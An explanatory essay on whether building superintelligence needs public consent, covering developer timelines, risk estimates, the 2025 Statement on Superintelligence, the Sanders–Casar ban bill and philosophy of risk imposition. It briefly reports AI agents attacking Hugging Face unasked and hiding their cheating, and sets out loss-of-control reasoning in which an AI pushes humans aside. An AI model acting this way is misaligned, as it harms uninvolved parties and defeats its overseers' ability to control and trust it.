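# Public consent and democratic legitimacy as reasons to slow the arrival of superintelligence

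## What is the argument that superintelligence needs public consent?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, persuasion and the design of further AI. Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2026, but several of the world's richest companies were trying to, and some of their leaders had said publicly that the attempt could end in catastrophe. The argument from consent is that these companies must not go ahead until the public, which would bear the risks, has agreed, and that the lack of agreement is reason enough to slow down, regardless of what engineers can show about safety. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a ban, drew on the same idea when it made public support one of its two conditions for lifting the ban.

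Some people use "superintelligence" more loosely. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, uses it to mean machines more intelligent than the smartest humans, a lower bar than far exceeding them at nearly everything. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that outperforms people at most tasks, and many researchers expect it to come before superintelligence. People can make the argument from consent without objecting to today's chatbots.

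### How close developers claimed to be in late 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies were talking about timelines of a few years at most. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that another year or two of existing trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is a little less than superintelligence in the strict sense, since geniuses are still human. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In November, Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, posted that "Superintelligence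 is arriving" in response to a mathematician at Anthropic who said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams called the claim unverified, though by November 26 the newsletter writer thezvi was treating it as settled in *AI #196*.

These are claims by people with products to sell, and the outside evidence is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. On November 5 it reported that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, though human researchers were still running the process. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, recounts that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, responded by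 moving his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The futurist Ramez Naam, by contrast, calculated in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He doubts there will be an intelligence explosion but expects very rapid progress either way. One of his points, that progress had not yet accelerated, is harder to maintain after METR's report. But METR relied on Anthropic's private data, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust, as Noahpinion notes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

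### What developers and scientists say about the danger

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad routes to disaster, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. New Humanist sets out the reasoning behind loss of control. A system may end up with goals that differ from its makers'. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a capable enough system would have a motive to push humans aside whatever its goals were. Today's systems cannot do this, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites.

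Insiders call their guess at the probability of such a disaster "p(doom)". At an Axios event in Washington on September 17, 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He had earlier said 10% to 25%. A year later he no longer wanted to give a figure. On CNN on September 12, 2026, he said that a single percentage sounds like a roll of the dice, when the danger is very low if the industry and governments choose well and could be higher than 10% if they choose badly (quoted in NDTV, *Can AI Kill Humans?*). In November, Amodei (2026) repeated the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and added that the right choices could make the risks very small, though never zero.

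In a CNN interview on August 12, 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, but called all such numbers wild guesses. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, has put it at around 20%, though Scribner does not date the estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), within ten years according to International Business Times' report on Amodei's CNN interview. Hubinger spoke up after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and written that senior people in the industry sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

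Other estimates are far from these figures. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks the catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the probability at 99.99%. A 2023 survey of AI experts found a median estimate of 5% for the probability of human extinction or permanent loss of human power in the next 100 years, New Humanist reports.

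Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Hubinger means that everybody dies within ten years, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover outcomes much less severe, and no one has a method for checking any of the estimates. They do show that several of the people building the technology, or working for those who do, believe it carries a serious chance of disaster for everyone and keep building it, which is where the complaint about consent starts.

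### The argument, step by step

Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, said on a podcast that six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes him in Daily Maverick. Harris claimed that the top AI executives will tell you there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that humanity gets wiped out, and that they are willing to take the bet. Of the odds executives have given publicly, only Musk's come close to that. "Did they ask us?" Harris said. Sidley adds that no country held a referendum.

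Put in order, the argument has four steps:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a chance of grave and perhaps irreversible harm, and to grave and perhaps irreversible change in how they live.
2. Nobody may expose people to such a risk, or such a change, unless those people have agreed to it.
3. The people who would bear the risk and the change have not agreed.
4. So nobody may build superintelligence until they have.

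Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, as drivers do to pedestrians. Pedestrians can keep off the road, but nobody could avoid the risk from superintelligence: a farmer who never touches a computer would bear the same risk of extinction as the developer's best customer. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to bear that risk. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and it had nothing to do with their task.

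thezvi describes a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If such a point exists, the public has to agree before it, because a later refusal would have no effect.

The first step also covers beneficial changes. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Das reports a 2025 post in which OpenAI conceded that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change. A person could welcome the cures and still object to not being consulted about changes to that contract.

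The second step is a moral principle, and whether it holds is a question for the ethics of risk. The third is a factual claim. Harris supports it by questioning whether anybody asked the eight billion people and whether they even know what the executives believe. Their knowledge matters because people can hardly agree to a risk they have never heard of.

The argument doesn't require a settled value for p(doom), but it does require that the danger or the change be grave, so someone who shares LeCun's view could reject the first step. Because the conclusion contains the word "until", this is an argument for delay, and the objection would lapse once the public agreed. Amodei's position sounds similar but is weaker. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slowing down would help by leaving time for public deliberation, but in November he still called a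 stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He treats public deliberation as one benefit of going slower, whereas the argument from consent requires the public to agree first.

### How it differs from the argument from safety

The more familiar case for slowing down is that nobody should build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it will not cause a catastrophe. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is of this kind. He wants the government to regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft, with technical tests and the power to block the release of any model that fails them. Aviation regulators inspect aircraft without asking the people who live under the flight path whether they consent.

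Most people who make one argument also make the other, which is why it helps to look at cases where they separate.

Suppose a company's engineers prove that a superintelligent system will never harm anyone, escape control or obey a criminal, and the company is ready to switch it on. Nobody outside the company asked for the system, and it will do nearly every job better than the person now doing it. Someone who cares only about safety has no objection left. Someone who holds the argument from consent says that the company must still wait, because the system will remake the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

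OpenAI has come close to making this argument. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, it warns that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that has the goals its makers intended) may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore calls how far superintelligence should exceed people a question that "society must answer". Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote the same day that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). But the rule OpenAI proposes for moving past each capability threshold is a safety test, in which developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with how well people can monitor the models, and the statement includes no step at which society gives its answer.

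In the reverse case, engineers think a system has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, but every country holds an honest, well-informed vote and 60% of the world's voters choose to build it, perhaps because many are ill and hope for a cure. Someone who cares about safety would still say no, because the vote doesn't change the risk. It is less obvious what the argument from consent implies. If a majority's decision counts as everyone's agreement, the public has consented and the argument gives no reason to wait. If each person has to agree individually, the other 40% have refused, and building must wait until they change their minds, which may never happen.

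### Four things called "consent"

So a great deal depends on what "agreed" means in the second step, and people use the word for at least four different things.

Individual consent is a person's own free and informed agreement, which they may refuse to give. A patient gives it by signing a form before a knee operation. If she refuses, the surgeon may not operate, however good the reasons for surgery.

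Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from what a person does, such as using a product or staying in a country. For example, a barber is entitled to expect payment from a man who sits down in his chair, even if the man never says he will pay.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if they were informed and reasonable, whether or not anyone asks them. An ambulance crew relies on it when treating an unconscious cyclist.

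Collective authorization is approval by a decision procedure that binds everyone in a group, including those who voted against. For example, if the owners in an apartment building vote to replace the elevator, a woman on the ground floor who voted no still has to pay her share.

The four numbered steps mean different things under each of these kinds of consent. If individual consent is required, it is hard to dispute that the people affected have not agreed, and the conclusion is severe because a single refusal is enough to block the project. If tacit consent is enough, a defender of the companies can argue that people have already consented, pointing to everyone who uses a chatbot. Hypothetical consent doesn't require asking anyone, so the dispute is about what informed and reasonable people would say, and a company might claim to know the answer. Collective authorization requires a vote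 of some kind, and someone has to decide who votes and on what question.

People who make this argument do not always say whether they mean individual consent or collective authorization. Harris talks about eight billion people whom nobody asked, which sounds like individual consent. Sidley quotes him with approval but wants to "put it to the vote", which is collective authorization, and admits he has no idea what would be on the ballot.

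Legitimacy is different from consent. It is the right of a person or body to make a decision for others, and it can exist without their agreement, as when a judge sentences a man who objects to the whole proceeding. Agreement can also exist without legitimacy. If a man tears down a derelict house that belongs to the city, his neighbors may all be delighted, but he still had no right to do it. Harris objects both that eight billion people did not agree and that six people are deciding for them. A parliament that licensed superintelligence over the protests of a third of its citizens might have a good claim to the right to decide but a poor claim to those citizens' consent.

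Amodei has raised the worry about legitimacy himself. According to International Business Times, he told CNN that he was uneasy about so few private companies holding so much of frontier AI, and that the technology "belongs to all of us". He could have this worry even if everyone were happy with what Anthropic was doing.

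## What did the 2025 call for public buy-in ask for, and what followed?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that stays in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". The only other text is a short preamble about the dangers, which range from economic obsolescence to extinction.

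The early signatories were an odd mix, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. It is the institute's press release for the launch, though the institute's website now dates it to March 2026. By July 26, 2026, the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the same petition run by Ekō, a campaign group. That is fewer than one in every 100,000 people alive, and all of them volunteered, so the count doesn't measure public opinion.

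Two earlier appeals had given the public no such role. In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but its condition for resuming was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, not public approval. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the statement, which committed them to no specific action.

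### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The Statement requires both safety and public consent before the ban is lifted, so the ban would block a harmless system that the public did not want as well as a dangerous one that most voters had chosen. The ban could also continue after both conditions were met, since "not lifted before" sets only the earliest point at which it could end.

One thing the call leaves unclear is which public has to approve. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said at the launch that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity "if this is OK. We did". But the institute's survey covered only the United States, home to about 4% of humanity. Hardin cites the survey as evidence that superintelligence lacks public buy-in. One of Hardin's figures, the 64% who want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, is about the call's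 other condition, scientific agreement on safety.

The call doesn't set a threshold either. "Strong" suggests more than a bare majority, but Hardin omits the word when summarizing the demand, and elsewhere complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent", as if the phrases meant the same thing. If 80% of Indians, 55% of Americans and 35% of Germans approved, whether the public had bought in would depend on the threshold and on whether one counted people or countries.

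"Buy-in" is also a strange word for permission. Managers usually seek buy-in for a plan they have already made, and they get it when enough of the staff come to support the plan. Of the four kinds of consent, collective authorization seems closest to buy-in, but it requires a procedure whose result binds people. Polls could show strong buy-in even if the government had never asked its citizens to decide anything.

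The Statement covers only the lifting of the ban, not what happens if the public later changes its mind. A government that lifted the ban in 2030 could presumably restore it in 2031 if voters had turned against the project, but that would not help past a point of no return. The public might therefore have only one chance to consent, which is a reason to set the threshold high and to want firmer evidence of support than one month of favorable polls.

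### The case against the wording

Some critics think the phrase "strong public buy-in" is empty. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, complained when the Statement came out that people might enjoy signing something so vague but could never turn it into policy. The vagueness would be a problem in a law, because a company that faces prosecution for building too early is entitled to know what conditions must be met first, and the phrase doesn't specify them.

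Others worry that requiring public buy-in implies a world authority. A ban in one country might only move the work elsewhere, so the ban would have to be global. Somebody would then have to judge when the world's public had bought in, stop anyone who went ahead early, and perhaps license whoever eventually built the system. A body that could do all this would have enormous power, and people who object to six executives deciding for everyone might not like it any better. Trump has a cruder version of this worry about international control of AI in general. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" it.

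Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, presents it as modest. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said at the launch, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. This defends the safety condition well but leaves out public buy-in. Bengio mentions the public but asks only that it have "a much stronger say", which is less than a power to block. The actor Stephen Fry went further than the text, saying that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never honestly agree that it is safe, so public opinion would make no difference.

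A better defense starts from the purpose the institute gives in the preamble, which is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A text with that purpose can leave the details to legislators, and Bannon and Rice would probably not both have signed one that specified a referendum or a new UN agency. It also doesn't need an exact threshold for public buy-in as long as the public plainly hasn't bought in. But a company may eventually produce a favorable poll and ask for the ban to end, and the Statement gives no way to tell whether that is enough support.

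The fear that a ban would require a world authority is not conclusive either. Most states have agreed to ban chemical weapons without creating a world government, and they could ban superintelligence by treaty in the same way. Lifting the ban would be harder. If each state consulted its own public, one refusal might hold up all the others, and if the states treated their publics as one, someone would have to count the responses.

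### From the Statement to the Sanders bill

Legislators took up the idea of a ban more readily than that of public buy-in. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Britain's parliament, debated a moratorium in early 2026, though such debates do not change the law. In March, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate to halt data centers until Congress enacts safeguards. In the bill's findings, published by his office in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, he quoted the 2023 letter and then the Statement.

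On September 3, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House).

The definition changed between those dates. The earlier version, in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have included much of what people call AGI. By September 23, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example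 by overthrowing the US government, regardless of how well it performs other tasks.

This threshold is still lower than the one in the Statement's preamble, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If "human" performance means an ordinary person's, the bill could ban a system that the best scientists would still easily outperform.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, any company wanting to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, the company would have to submit its plans before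 development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

Casar also highlighted the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but its deception provision might cover existing systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

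People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls.

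Some employees of the companies the bill would restrain endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said it preferred "a more measured approach".

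### A permanent ban and a conditional one

The sponsors call their ban on superintelligence permanent. Their summary and press releases give no end date and no condition for lifting it, such as scientific consensus or public support. A later Congress could repeal the ban, as it could any statute, for any reason and with or without public support.

The pause on advanced AI does have conditions, but they depend on officials. The department has to hire its staff and write its rules, with advice from a board of experts. Neither part of the bill includes a condition like public buy-in. Someone who accepted the "until" form of the argument from consent could support the bill for now as a way to halt development, but would have to object to the word "permanent", because it would rule out superintelligence even if the public came to want it.

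Sanders seems to want more than a vote in Congress, though one could argue that Congress is how Americans authorize things, so a ban it passed would be the public's answer. In his Senate office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he said that "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." People in other countries have no vote in Congress, and the bill offers them only diplomacy aimed at a result its sponsors have already chosen.

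In a Senate speech on December 2, 2026, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". Most of his case was about safety. He said that a toy that killed children would cause an uproar, and that health departments shut restaurants whose food makes customers sick (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

Elsewhere in the speech, Sanders said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to block or limit new data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Those votes have real consequences, but they were about buildings, and a person could vote against a data center because of the noise or the electricity bill. He also urged Congress to stand up to the industry's campaign contributions and lobbying, as Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* reports. That complaint is about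 legitimacy, and it bears on whether a vote in Congress can stand in for the public's agreement.

Common Dreams adds that the speech came after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, for fear that people could lose control of them. As recently as November, Amodei had called a stop infeasible and undesirable. Sanders may welcome the halt, but it was a private company's decision, as building the models had been, and the company could reverse it in the same way.

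Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in the session of Congress that starts in January 2027, but as it stands the bill would not make public consent a condition of building superintelligence. No government had enacted a ban on superintelligence by March 2026, according to *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and none appears to have required public consent for building it since.

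## Is it wrong to put people at risk without their consent?

The argument for a law requiring public consent before anyone builds superintelligence depends largely on its second step, that nobody may expose people to a grave risk without their consent. Philosophers often start with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out. Nearly everyone thinks the man wronged his friend, although he caused no injury or fear.

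It is hard to say why putting people at risk without their consent would be wrong. Steigleder asks in *Risk and Rights* how imposing a risk can infringe anybody's rights if a risk is only a possible harm. The question matters here because superintelligence may turn out well. Its builders could then say that they had harmed nobody, and anyone who still thought they had no right to take the risk would need to explain why.

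### Fear and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick describes each person's rights as a boundary around them. Others may cross it with the person's consent, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her. Nozick asks why people shouldn't also be free to cross it without consent, provided they compensate the person afterwards.

One of his answers is that people who are compensated without being asked get no share of the gain. Suppose you would pay up to $500 to hold a party in my garden and I would accept as little as $100. If you have to ask, we will probably settle on a price in between. If you can hold the party without asking and compensate me afterwards, you owe me only the $100 that leaves me no worse off, and you keep the whole $400 gain.

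Nozick's other main answer is about fear. A man who slips, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 in a lawsuit may feel lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month afraid. Most people who live under such a threat would never have an arm broken, so they would get no compensation for their fear. Nozick concludes that society may ban acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated for any injury.

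Nozick doesn't want to ban every risky act that people haven't agreed to, because sometimes nobody can know in advance who the victim will be, and the act may be very useful. A railway can endanger a passerby as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, and we allow the railway because it is worth having. One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid anything above a fixed value, but Nozick's own tradition holds that stealing a penny violates a person's rights, so any fixed value would look arbitrary. He admits he knows of no satisfactory theory of which risks to allow.

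The best objection is that fear explains too little, since the sleeping friend felt none. Nozick wonders in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquilizers instead of money. An AI company could likewise try to reassure everybody, and people who had never heard of the danger would have no complaint based on fear. Yet keeping them ignorant would surely make things worse. This objection doesn't apply to the argument about price, because a person can get a bad deal without being afraid.

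### A right against risk

In "Imposing Risks" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes imposing a risk from causing harm. Someone can impose a risk repeatedly without ever causing the harm it threatens, so if imposing the risk is wrong, something other than that harm must make it wrong. She also considers a case in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbor's death. Thomson holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove.

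Critics reply that both claims can't be true. All she did was turn on the stove, so if that was permissible, she did nothing she ought not to have done. I find the critics persuasive, but their point doesn't clear a reckless developer of blame. If what matters is whether the act was reasonable at the time, good luck would not excuse launching a system that had a serious chance of killing everyone.

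David McCarthy goes further and argues that people have a right against others imposing risks of harm on them. Protection from harm is central to rights, and he thinks it would be very surprising if the morality of risking harm had no important connection with the morality of causing it. Smith (2024) supports this idea in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* by noting that you may use force to stop someone from playing Russian roulette on you, and that a court may punish him even if the chamber was empty. Both are easy to explain if he was violating that right.

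The standard objection is that such a right would bring life to a halt. Turning on a stove exposes the neighbors to a tiny chance of fire, so nobody could cook dinner without asking them. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm considers two ways out, which are to count only risks above some threshold, or to allow people to infringe the right if they compensate those affected. He finds significant practical problems with both, and thinks the objection looks fatal unless somebody can say where the threshold lies. (Sven Ove Hansson's alternative is to accept risks that belong to a social system that works to the advantage of the person exposed.)

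But we don't need to know exactly where the threshold lies to know that the risk in Russian roulette is above it. A 10% chance of killing everyone, the low end of Hinton's range, would expose each of eight billion people to the same risk as Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers. The objection from paralysis is much stronger if the true chance is tiny, as LeCun thinks.

Smith suspects that the difficulty comes from thinking about risk only in terms of probability. He proposes also asking how normal it would be for the harm to follow. If my stove burns down the house next door, something unusual must have happened that calls for an explanation, but a loaded chamber coming up in Russian roulette doesn't need one. Much of the dispute about superintelligence could be described in these terms. People who think that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to push humans aside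 would expect disaster unless somebody prevents it, whereas their opponents think disaster would require a bizarre malfunction.

### Autonomy and domination

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone can wrong them by narrowing their choices. He compares it to laying a death trap in someone's path. The walker may never step on it, but he has fewer safe routes, and an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. Oberdiek also thinks the person who lays the trap claims an authority over someone else's life that he doesn't have.

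A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, offers a counterexample that also involves a revolver. Someone points the gun at you while you eat dinner and pulls the trigger, but nothing happens and you never notice. Once the danger has passed, you have all the options you had before, so it is hard to say how your autonomy suffered. Maheshwari (2021) similarly concludes that risk harms people only through its consequences, such as psychological distress, and does not by itself set back their interest in autonomy.

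The objection is weaker in the case of superintelligence, because the danger would last for years. Some people would change what they study, how they save or whether they have children. But these people know about the danger, and their loss is a consequence of the kind Maheshwari accepts. Oberdiek still needs to explain what people lose if they don't know about the danger.

A year later, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, looked for the wrong in the relationship between the people who impose a risk and the people exposed to it. One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tires of experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. After one of the cars nearly hit the O'Polkas' ten-year-old son, his mother said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Harris says almost the same thing about superintelligence.

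Maheshwari and Nyholm's account borrows from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with him at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. They argue that imposing a risk can put people in a similar position. In Arizona the companies held most of the power, the residents depended on them for their safety, and no procedure required anyone to consult the residents. The companies had also moved their tests there to escape stricter rules in California. On this view the O'Polkas had grounds for complaint even though the car missed their son.

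This account seems to me to fit the complaint against AI companies best. It explains why an executive's good intentions don't settle the matter, and why offering people money helps so little, since they would depend on him just as much after he paid them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the same idea to superintelligence itself. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that governed people would dominate them if they had no effective way to contest what it did, so the complaint might still hold after a successful launch.

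One objection is that the account covers too much, since a man throwing a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to a small risk, at his own discretion and without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that this is a reason not to throw the frisbee, but that the pleasure of the game can outweigh it. AI companies could likewise claim that the benefits they bring outweigh the domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the benefits the O'Polkas might eventually get from self-driving cars don't outweigh their complaint, but they don't say how large the benefits would have to be.

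The account also fits children poorly. It relies on Philip Pettit's theory of domination, which he meant for relations between adults, and about a quarter of the people superintelligence would endanger are under fifteen. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that some risks must be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care.

The domination account also requires less than individual consent. If a legislature could inspect a company, refuse it permission and shut it down, the company's power would no longer be arbitrary, even over citizens who had voted against the license. The account is therefore a better argument for public control than for giving each person a right to refuse.

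### Jonas's wager

These accounts treat the end of humanity like any other grave harm, only larger. The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought it needed its own rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he observed that all action involves some gambling, and that gambling inevitably means sometimes staking what belongs to others. He thought this could be justified in an emergency. A statesman may risk his country's existence in a war to save it from destruction or enslavement, but he may not risk it to make a secure country more prosperous. Jonas's reason was that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. But he held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity for any prize.

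Part of Jonas's reason is that future people can't agree to their own non-existence, and we can't presume that they would. So on his view, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not make the bet permissible. This goes further than the argument from public consent, under which the project could go ahead once the public had agreed.

Taken literally, a rule against putting people at risk without their consent forbids too much. Before a particle collider opened near New York in 2000, physicists reviewed the suggestion that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They found the danger negligible, but nobody can prove that such a probability is exactly zero, so the rule would have prohibited running the collider.

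It is also unclear what the rule requires when humanity is already in danger. Suppose a comet has a 20% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and the only means of deflecting it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Refusing to act would be a much worse gamble than acting. The sensible reading of Jonas is that nobody may raise the total danger to humanity for gain, but people may take a smaller risk to escape a larger one.

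On that reading, Amodei's cures for major diseases would not justify the bet, because humanity can survive without them, though a patient who will die waiting may not accept that a cure is merely a gain. A company would have a stronger case if it argued that superintelligence lowers the total risk of extinction, perhaps by stopping engineered plagues, but it would also have to explain why we can't wait. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping us out each year, and superintelligence would have a 10% chance of doing so if built now but only 5% after ten more years of safety research. Waiting those ten years would add about 1 percentage point of risk from the other dangers and remove 5 points of risk from superintelligence.

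Companies more often argue that if they don't build superintelligence, somebody less careful will. That may be true of each company taken alone. But the danger they point to is other people doing what Jonas forbids, and an agreement that bound all of them would remove that danger.

### Why superintelligence is not like driving

Drivers and airlines also kill people who never agreed to the risk, yet few of us think they need everyone's consent. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whose argument Nozick discusses, argued that this may be fair because people would accept a system in which everyone may impose normal risks on everyone else. Each person gains the freedom to drive in return for putting up with other drivers. Nozick objected that a child killed on the road never got to use that freedom.

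Superintelligence is a much worse bargain on these terms. A farmer in Malawi can't impose a comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders, so they are not exchanging risks. He might get better medicine if all goes well, but profits and power would go first to the people who chose the risk.

Unlike someone who is afraid of flying, he also can't opt out. The philosopher Aaron James, whose view Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, thinks that people have a basic interest in avoiding risks they don't personally control, and that one way to respect it is to give them a suitable opportunity to control their own exposure. The only such opportunity anyone could be offered here is a say in whether the project goes ahead.

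When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and airlines fix the other planes, which is a large part of how flying became safe. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the failure, or to pay or receive compensation. Nozick suggested that a person could benefit from the compensation for his own death by selling the right to it to a company while he is alive, but that only works if the company expects somebody to be around to pay.

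### How large is a 10% risk?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within 30 years. If the danger is the same each year, the annual risk p satisfies (1 − p)^30 = 0.9, so p is about 0.35%, or 1 in 285.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive regulates workplaces and industrial plants. Its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an activity carried out in the wider interest of society. Even below that limit, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk of 1 in 285 is about 35 times the limit.

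Even if the 10% estimate is ten times too high, the annual risk is still more than three times the limit. The 30-year risk would have to be about 0.3% to meet the limit. The 2023 survey's median of 5% over 100 years works out to roughly 1 in 1,950 a year, five times the limit, although that median also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

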